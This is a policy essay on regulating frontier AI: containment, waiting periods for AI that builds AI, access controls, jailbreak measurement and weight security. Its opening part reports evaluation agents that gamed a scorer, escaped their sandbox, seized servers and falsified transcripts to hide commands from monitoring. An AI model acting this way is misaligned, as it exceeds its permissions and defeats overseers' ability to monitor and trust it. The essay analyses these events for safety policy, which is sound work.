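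Some of the tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, who posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

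METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

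By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security staff noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in.

METR's figures have limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the earlier episodes during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. OpenAI's account, which does cover them, agrees with METR's in outline.

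### What a containment rule could require

OpenAI had not given these agents internet access, but every sandbox could reach the package server, which did have access, and the agents used it to pass on their requests. A rule that only barred test agents from the internet might therefore not have helped. A useful rule would cover everything a sandbox can reach, and everything those systems can reach in turn.

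Requiring testing would not be enough either. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Under the company's new, more demanding standard, a single compromised service should not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. An inspector could check this by deliberately taking over one service and seeing what it gives access to.

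Permissions are easier to inspect because an inspector can read the settings. In June, agents had already obtained administrator rights on the package server. A rule could require that agents get only the access their tasks need and that their credentials expire quickly. But the Hugging Face passwords and keys that the agents first used belonged to outsiders who had accidentally made them public. No permission setting at OpenAI could have changed that, so stopping the attack would have depended on isolation.

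In its own account, OpenAI is most critical of its monitoring. The company already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most agents that its staff used for coding, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight of this incident, and they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

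Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that reading a model's reasoning offers much practical protection, because spotting bad behaviour in one transcript is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions. A monitor that wrongly flags one transcript in a thousand will raise a thousand false alarms per million. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like that works only if severe alerts are rare, so a regulator would need to know the false-alarm rate as well as whether the lab is monitoring.

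An alert also has to reach somebody who will act on it. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the alarm did not stop the evaluation. In early July, the security team rebuilt the package server after an outage, incidentally erasing the message board. The leaders of that response did not understand what the board was, the evaluations resumed, and agents had built a new one by 8 July. A law can require a monitor as part of regulating the technology, but who reads the alerts and who may stop a run depend on how the company is organized.

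OpenAI left safeguards off in this test to measure the model's full ability. It found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by more than a hundredfold. Requiring labs to use their product safeguards in testing would get in the way of measuring full ability, so a better rule is probably to require stricter isolation the more safeguards a lab removes.

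Even some people who are wary of regulation support containment rules. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to govern AI through existing laws for each industry, but finds security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals. He also wants labs to watch for unauthorised agent activity, report serious incidents with internal models and reassess their controls regularly. He mentions that in September, after OpenAI began tightening its defences, another internal model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. A fixed list of precautions would quickly go out of date in these conditions, which is a reason for rules to specify the required result and leave the method to the lab.

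### What current law reaches

The EU AI Act is written mainly for models that companies place on the European market, and lawyers disagree about whether it can cover a model that never leaves the lab. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds four readings of the article on scope that would cover internal use, then tests them against the Act's exemptions for research. The Act applies, for example, to a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in Europe, and to a foreign company if people in Europe use its system's output.

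Those provisions concern AI systems, while the systemic-risk duties concern models. A recital connects the two by treating a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their obligations. This last point is probably the best argument for covering in-house models, although a recital only guides how courts read the Act and can't create a duty on its own. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), written in response to the Hugging Face incident, concludes that companies cannot assume their in-house models are out of scope.

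Küsters reaches the opposite conclusion about the incident itself, that there was no clear way to report it to the EU's AI Office because OpenAI was testing the model and had not released it. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it requires developers to report serious incidents once their models are on the market. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

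Küsters seems right about a model that a lab only tests. The exemption fits less well for a model that writes the lab's production code every day, because that is ordinary work rather than testing. Under the Commission's broad definition of a model, a research version might also count as part of a product already on sale in Europe if the two share a pretraining run.

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. Because the summary covers only assessments the developer has made, one that rarely assesses internal use will have little to report. A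 summary covering a week-long attack may also arrive long after the attack has ended.

The law's incident reports are due sooner, within 15 days, but it is unclear whether the July break-in would qualify. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. A model's deception of its developer counts on much the same terms as in Anthropic's proposed framework, so it doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A regulator could make a decent case that the break-in qualifies as deception, because the agents tried to disguise their actions in their own transcripts and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not the company.

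The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that the incident helped to prompt, generally excludes anything that happens during structured testing. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the July break-in might therefore fall outside the bill. An exception for tests makes sense when the bad behaviour stays inside the test. A drafter could word it so that it no longer applies once an agent reaches a system outside the test environment.

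The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries would be much like California's, and its emergency orders could also cover internal use. But its public reports are due only when a model is deployed, so a research model like OpenAI's would never have one. The July attack resembles the bill's example of a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, though the known damage was far less than a billion dollars. A lab could treat the attack as a warning about future risk or as a minor security problem, and under the bill the lab would make the initial assessment.

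The existing provisions on internal use require a lab to assess and report the risks. Representative Subramanyam wants to add containment language that would go further by prescribing practices for language models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). A lab would then have to follow rules on how it runs the model.

States might still be able to regulate containment if the bill passed. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would override state laws only on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If that is right, California would probably lose its quarterly summaries, but a state law on how labs isolate their test agents could survive.

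### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

Containment limits what a model does without permission, but it doesn't stop a lab from deliberately using the model to build a more capable one, which may then help build the next. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the worry is that it could happen faster than people can check the results.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposes a speed limit for AI self-improvement, which Amodei presents as a spectrum. At one end, labs have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and considers it dangerous for any company to attempt. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first,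 during which a lab could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

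A wait also gives testers time before the rest of the lab depends on the model. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some problems take longer to surface as models improve, such as those that involve many agents, long tasks or memory. OpenAI's timeline gives a rough idea of how long this can take. An agent left the first known message on the package server on 12 May, and the first known internet access came 14 days later, on 26 May. Two weeks therefore seems barely long enough for a wait, although these events happened during training and do not show what a test after training would have found.

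### How much time a wait would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to the proposal. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's own estimates, which use earlier milestones.

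| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
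| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The delays are short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the lab continues its research during the wait with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose researchers work 3.5 times as fast with the old model as they would unaided, and 4 times as fast with the new one. Over 60 days with the old model, they do 210 days' worth of unaided work instead of 240. With the new model, they then make up the missing 30 days in about a week.

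That small loss recurs with every model, and each delayed model also starts speeding up research later, so the total loss can exceed the length of a single wait. The loss grows if models improve in bigger steps. If the old model doubled the speed of research and the new one quadrupled it, the same 60-day wait would set research back a month. A fixed wait therefore slows a lab more when self-improvement is fast. Amodei wants this effect, and compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

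All these estimates use the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of wide distributions. He also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous. A rule that covered only major new models would cause less delay.

Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, the first 14 days of waiting gain 37 days, and the next 46 gain another 89. If further waiting gained time at the second rate, gaining one year would require waiting about six months.

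### Too short, or too vague

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough once self-improvement takes off, for a total wait of 84 days. That total overstates the delay if research continues with older models in the meantime, as it does in the forecasts. Häggström thinks the labs should stop rather than slow down.

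Lifland also wants much more time. He calls waiting periods promising but recommends a longer one, and he sees some value in Anthropic practising with 14 days. His group believes that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably required. He is more hopeful about caps on the computing power that labs use for AI research. Unlike a waiting period, such a cap would also restrict research with old models.

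These critics are right that 60 days is much shorter than a year, but that may not count against passing the rule, since an agency could extend an existing wait much faster than a legislature could create one. The agency would need a basis for its decisions, though, and nobody has yet proposed a test result that would justify 180 days instead of 60.

Lorica objects that self-improvement has no clear, enforceable definition. He asks whether it includes a coding agent improving a training pipeline, or an agent running experiments and selecting the best results, so he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. He is more comfortable with short delays to complete safety testing, which he considers a reasonable compromise, and with requiring labs to evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors, though he doubts that a lab's own evaluation would be enough.

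Patel supports the wait but would have the lab release the model first. The lab could use the model to build its successor only after at least 90 days of public access. Patel reasons that if a lab doesn't trust its safeguards enough to sell a model, it should trust them even less in the data centre where the model builds its successor. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to get ahead during the wait.

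Public release would let more people look for faults, and it would stop labs from keeping their best models secret while using them for research. But a public version that refuses to do AI research would reveal little about how the model behaves when it does such research. Lorica makes a similar point about access to a lab's research tools and training systems. The amendment would also push labs to release models they might otherwise hold back for good reasons, such as their skill at making weapons. Patel answers that a lab that can't make a model safe for the public shouldn't use it for research either. That position is consistent, but it would give a lab in a race a strong motive to judge its filters adequate.

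### What the law would have to define

A rule that sets a waiting period must define what counts as a new model, a large enough advance, and research use. Lorica's objection mainly concerns research use, but the other two are also hard to define.

#### A new model

The Commission's broad definition would be useless here, because a lab could greatly improve a model without triggering a new waiting period. annawang instead applies the rule to each checkpoint. The developer gives an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. The developer must then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint for anything beyond safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

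Under this scheme, a lab could file a new checkpoint every day. With a 60-day wait, its researchers would then always work with a model 60 days old. If a lab urgently needed a newer checkpoint to deal with an incident, the auditor could release it early for that purpose alone.

Continued training of the same model would not count as use. annawang considered blocking it too, but that would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and ideas for better training would accumulate during the delay and then all take effect at once.

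A hash identifies only a model's weights. A lab could give an old checkpoint a better scaffold, or far more inference compute, and make it much more capable at research without filing anything. To cover this, the law would have to restart the waiting period whenever a lab makes a large change to how it runs a model, and no hash can identify such changes.

#### A large enough advance

Amodei's proposal applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the law has to specify a baseline for comparison. Suppose the threshold is a gain of five points on a general index, and a lab's checkpoints improve by one point a week. If the law compares each checkpoint with the previous one, none of them has to wait. annawang avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so the lab reaches the threshold in the fifth week. A minimum capability level would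 exempt harmless small models.

Someone also has to measure the advance before the wait begins, when there has been little time for testing. annawang would let the developer make the initial judgment and penalise it if the model later turned out to be covered. But an index score can be uncertain by several points, as Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.1 showed, so a developer could often defend an estimate just below the threshold. A simpler rule would require a wait for every checkpoint above the minimum, however small the improvement. This is closer to what Lifland's forecast assumes, and it would remove disputes over whether an advance is significant, but it would also delay many trivial updates.

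#### Research use

Amodei's version and Anthropic's commitment both depend on purpose, since they prohibit work that is meant to make future models more capable. annawang would prohibit all internal use except safety testing. The difference shows up in ordinary tasks:

| Task during the wait | Ban based on purpose | Ban on all use except safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the company's billing software | Allowed | Prohibited |
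| Making calculations on the lab's chips more efficient | Depends on whether the chips train models or serve customers | Prohibited |
| Writing training text for the next model | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Running experiments and choosing the best design | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Looking for dishonest behaviour in another model | Unclear, since the results may also make that model more useful | Unclear, depending on whose safety the test concerns |

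The ban based on purpose would burden the lab less, but an inspector would have to decide why an engineer asked for a piece of code. The same improvement can serve both customers and research, and a lab could honestly describe it either way. Under the broader ban, almost any internal session outside the testing team would be a violation, and an inspector could identify these sessions from access records. Labs would resist the broader ban more because they would lose up to three months of ordinary help from each new model.

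Neither version settles how customers may use the model during the wait. If a lab sells a new model on the first day of the wait, a rival could use that model to improve its own models while the lab that made it could not. The law could prohibit all frontier developers from using the model for research during the wait. Developers would then need to know when each rival's wait had started, and the seller might have to identify customers who do frontier research.

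Enforcement would depend heavily on records of what each model did, and the July incident showed that models can falsify them. METR found that agents had developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and had used it successfully in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. A lab's logs would therefore be poor evidence if the regulated model could alter them. The law would need records from systems the model could not tamper with, such as the software that assigns chips to each job. It would also need people inside the lab, either staff or embedded evaluators, who could compare those records with the lab's actual work.

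## Access to hosted models

Every request to a lab's hosted model passes through computers that the lab owns or rents, so even after release the lab can turn a customer away, block some kinds of request or shut off the service. A law can specify how the lab must use these controls, and most of them leave records that an inspector can check.

| Control | What a rule could require | How to measure compliance |
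|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Verify anyone who gets its most dangerous abilities | Submit applications with false credentials and count how many succeed |
| Which abilities are switched on | Block a list of tasks for ordinary users | Send the live service a fixed set of harmful and legitimate requests |
| How much it may run | Cap each customer's use across all of its accounts | Compare usage records with evidence of which accounts belong together |
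| Whether customers can fine-tune it | Repeat the safeguard tests on each fine-tuned version | Pick versions at random and rerun the tests |
| Whether the lab can withdraw it | Cut off a customer, a country or everyone within a set time | Hold a drill and record when the last request gets an answer |

A cap on token use does little by itself, because a customer who can open a thousand accounts can get around any per-account limit. AISI's finding that models succeed at more cyber tasks with more tokens is still a reason to ration use.

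Fine-tuning is easier to supervise on a hosted model than on an open-weight one, because the lab runs the training and can test the result. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, lists "enabling a new fine-tuning capability" as an example of a substantial modification. A lab that added this option would therefore have to publish a new report, but the bill doesn't clearly require one for each version that customers make.

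### One model under two names

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this differential access. Companies that make widely used software could look for flaws in it before attackers got a comparable model. The programme began with about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud, cybersecurity and financial firms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

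Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company released a public version less than three months later. That version, Claude Fable 5, uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user. Approved Mythos users got the model without the cyber filters.

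| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations |
| Early June | Anthropic adds about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 opens to the public, and Mythos 5 to approved organisations |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
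| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows Fable's biology filters |
| September | Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws; Mythos 5.1 goes only to US organisations |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 opens to the public, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

A rule based on training compute or capability applies equally to Fable and Mythos because they have the same weights. Their risks differ because Anthropic deploys them differently. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification works fairly well here, since it covers significant changes in deployment. Opening a model to the public after a trial with 50 companies would probably qualify, and so might lifting the filters for some users.

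The bill would also treat the April release as a deployment, unless the partners were mainly evaluating or developing the model. They were using it to secure their own software, so Anthropic would have had to publish a report. Anthropic's own proposal is looser, requiring a system card (its name for such a report) only when a developer deploys a model for general access. Its half-yearly risk reports would still cover a model that only a few partners can use, but possibly months after the release.

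### Whether Mythos was dangerous enough to restrict

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It separates finding a software flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. To measure exploit writing, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months.

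Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many benchmarks and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On the index, GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of trend.

The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so much of the rise may reflect more searching. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

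The review concludes that wide access to the model would probably have forced defenders to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks, though it doesn't assess whether Anthropic was right to restrict access. The finding supports a temporary restriction on writing exploits. The case for restricting the search for flaws is weaker, because earlier models were already good at finding them. If other developers kept to the trend, they would reach the same level about seven months later, so holding back one model could give defenders some extra months at most.

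Anthropic later set a similar limit. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says the public can use that model to find vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them.

Other models also quickly overtake restricted ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores on a test of carrying out complete cyberattacks. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use in September, scored 61.7 percent. By November the company's everyday model, Opus 5.5, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off. A rule that restricted Mythos by name would not have covered Opus 5.5, despite its higher score, so a rule should list the abilities to restrict in any model.

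Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model nobody else could evaluate. AISI's tests partly address the complaint, and a law could go further by guaranteeing evaluators access.

### How to measure a safeguard

Testers can measure Fable's filters through the public service, without seeing the weights. The simplest test is to send harmful requests and count how many the model fulfils. One of Anthropic's outside partners did this with requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the tester used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

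A score of zero means little without the number of attempts. If a tester sends 300 requests and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who automated 10,000 similar requests might succeed about 100 times. The partner also tested only single requests, while real attackers can keep trying over a long conversation.

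Resistance to deliberate attack is harder to express as a number. A jailbreak is a technique that gets round safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak in Fable 5. Testers found none in over 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Failed attempts are useful evidence only if the testers were skilled, so a rule would have to specify who does the testing and for how long.

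Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Raters consider how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0. The draft gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, but today it would rate 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

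The industry's scale counts other AI models among the existing tools, which conflicts with the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, information can still count toward catastrophic risk if another foundation model provides it, while on the scale the same information may count as adding nothing. A legislature that adopted the scale would have to settle this, because otherwise each carelessly released model would lower the severity ratings of other models' jailbreaks.

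The third thing to measure is how often the filters block legitimate work. At launch they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but the false-refusal rate can't be determined from that figure. If one session in 10,000 were a real attack and the filters triggered in 5 percent, they would interrupt 500 of every 10,000 sessions, and at least 499 of those would be legitimate.

The figures have improved since. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. With Fable 5.1, programmers using the company's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions from the cyber filters. Part of that second drop came from a policy change that allowed the search for flaws, and part came from better filters. A regulator would need to test the filters on a fixed set of legitimate requests to separate the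 two effects.

Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, comparing their scores also shows how much the filters reduce ordinary performance. On one coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. On a science benchmark, the gap between the 5.2 versions was only 0.7 points.

If a law set only a minimum rate for blocking harmful requests, a lab could easily comply by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic did almost that in biology at first, so that it could release the model for other work. Tightening a filter also usually means flagging more harmless requests. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's cyber filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A regulator should therefore require labs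 to report both the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless requests flagged, measured on the same version of the filters in the same week.

Some safeguards are invisible to the people they affect. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models without telling users. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. It later made the limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Even if such cases are rare, a researcher who unknowingly gets worse answers may draw wrong conclusions. A law could require the service to tell users whenever it limits its help in this way, and an inspector could check compliance by sending requests that should trigger the limits.

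These measurements could also determine when a lab widens access in a staged release. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to all users if it could develop strong enough safeguards, and it then decided for itself when they were ready. A law could instead set a condition for each stage, such as a fixed number of hours of outside testing without a jailbreak above level 2. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary version of the first stage, in which developers offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The order gives officials time to test the model but sets no standard for passing.

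### Checking who the user is

The June order led Anthropic to cut off Americans as well as foreign nationals, because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. After learning of the Amazon finding, the government had used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. A law firm's note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they now need controls for checking users' nationality.

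Requiring every lab to record nationality in advance would mean collecting identity documents from a very large number of people. Anthropic put Fable's users in the hundreds of millions. It seems more proportionate to give ordinary users the filtered model and verify people only before lifting a filter, as Anthropic does in its programmes for security teams and life scientists.

Verifying an organisation doesn't identify each person who uses the model. Under Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists, the company verifies a lab's principal investigator, who can then add the lab's other researchers. This is convenient, and probably fine for the ordinary models the plan covers. If a similar system gave access to Mythos, Anthropic would depend on the investigator's judgment about everyone else. Anyone who stole an approved account would also gain its permissions. Anthropic's framework would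 therefore require anyone with access to a version with reduced safeguards to maintain correspondingly strong security.

Identity checks also need monitoring to back them up, because an approved user can still misuse a model. Some attacks only become visible across many requests, so Anthropic by default keeps records of all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days. Business customers disliked this, so the company is developing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

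A rule could require monitoring of a minimum share of traffic, with few exceptions, but it would also have to specify who reads the alerts. Under the new system, the customer does any human review by default, which protects trade secrets but would be useless if the customer is the attacker.

### Limits on distillation

Distillation lets a company copy some of a hosted model's abilities without having its weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

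Sources disagree about how much the copying helped. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington sees the copying as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors.

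Lawmakers have a safety reason to regulate distillation even if the copying is legal. The copy's developer may release it without adequate safeguards, and may train it with far less compute than the legal thresholds. In that case, limiting access to the original model is one of the few ways a law can affect the copy.

The limits are hard to enforce because distillers spread their requests over thousands of fake accounts. If 2,000 accounts each collected a million tokens a day, about as much as a heavy user of coding agents might, they would have 100 billion tokens in 50 days. That would cost $4 million at Fable 5.2's list price for output, which a large company could easily afford, and no single account would look strange.

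Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts as well as for suspicious requests. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, and Fable 5.1 restricts what new accounts can do with the record of its earlier reasoning. A law could require a lab to have such defences and to report attacks. Anthropic's framework proposes channels for reporting attacks to the government and to other developers, who could then look for the same accounts.

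Compliance would be difficult to measure because a lab can count only the distillation attempts it catches. A regulator could hire a contractor to attempt a small distillation without warning the lab's security staff, and see how many tokens the contractor collected before the lab noticed. The regulator would also have to watch for overuse of the rule. A lab profits from blocking competitors, so it may be tempted to label ordinary research on its models as distillation.

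### Who benefits and who has to wait

Access rules let someone choose who gets the best tools. In April, Anthropic chose mostly large firms. Since then, the US government has had a growing influence on who gets access. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

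Supporters of restricted access can answer that it also benefits people without access. When a browser company fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the browser is safer. This argument holds for widely used software, but restricted access does little for a hospital running an old system that no Glasswing partner maintains. The hospital would need access itself or help from someone who has it.

Anthropic objected to the June order on procedural grounds. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wants a transparent process set out in statute. It also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The government reserved the right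 to reimpose the controls, and other developers can't tell from those terms what would trigger a similar order against them.

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. The same principle should apply when a lab decides which customers get an unfiltered model. A law could require the lab to publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and offer a way to appeal. The regulator could then compare approval rates and waiting times by country and by size of organisation.

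The burden on legitimate users is easier to document. Biologists lost the most, because dangerous and useful work in their field often look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic expected to give some researchers access to an unfiltered version within weeks. In August, the public version was still unusable for professional biology. By September, the company had enrolled the first participants in its access programme.

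Anthropic replies that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the filters. Programmers and accountants have good reason to accept that argument, since they got the model sooner. Biologists were no worse off than they would have been with a delay, but once other customers had the model, the company had less commercial reason to improve the filters quickly.

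Security researchers face a narrower problem, because Fable can now help them find a flaw but still sends requests for exploits and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) to a weaker model. Epoch AI's review suggests that this matters for defence because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from chasing false alarms. Approved teams can get this ability through Anthropic's verification programme. The burden on everyone else depends largely on how long approval takes, so a rule that requires verification should also set a deadline for deciding on applications.

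## Protection and release of model weights

The controls on a hosted model work only while the lab holds every copy of the weights. Anyone else with a copy can run and retrain the model without filters or records. They can also copy the weights again at almost no cost, so neither the lab nor a government can be sure of recovering every copy.

Weights are easier to regulate because they are a definite object. A lab can list the machines that hold them and log who opens them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a lab's research methods are harder to guard because they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads. Weights leave a lab when someone steals them or the developer publishes them.

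### Guarding weights against theft

The size of frontier weights makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy that in under 14 minutes. If the lab limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the copy would take more than 11 days, and somebody might notice it. A lab can tolerate tight limits because the text it sends to users is small, at about four megabytes per million tokens.

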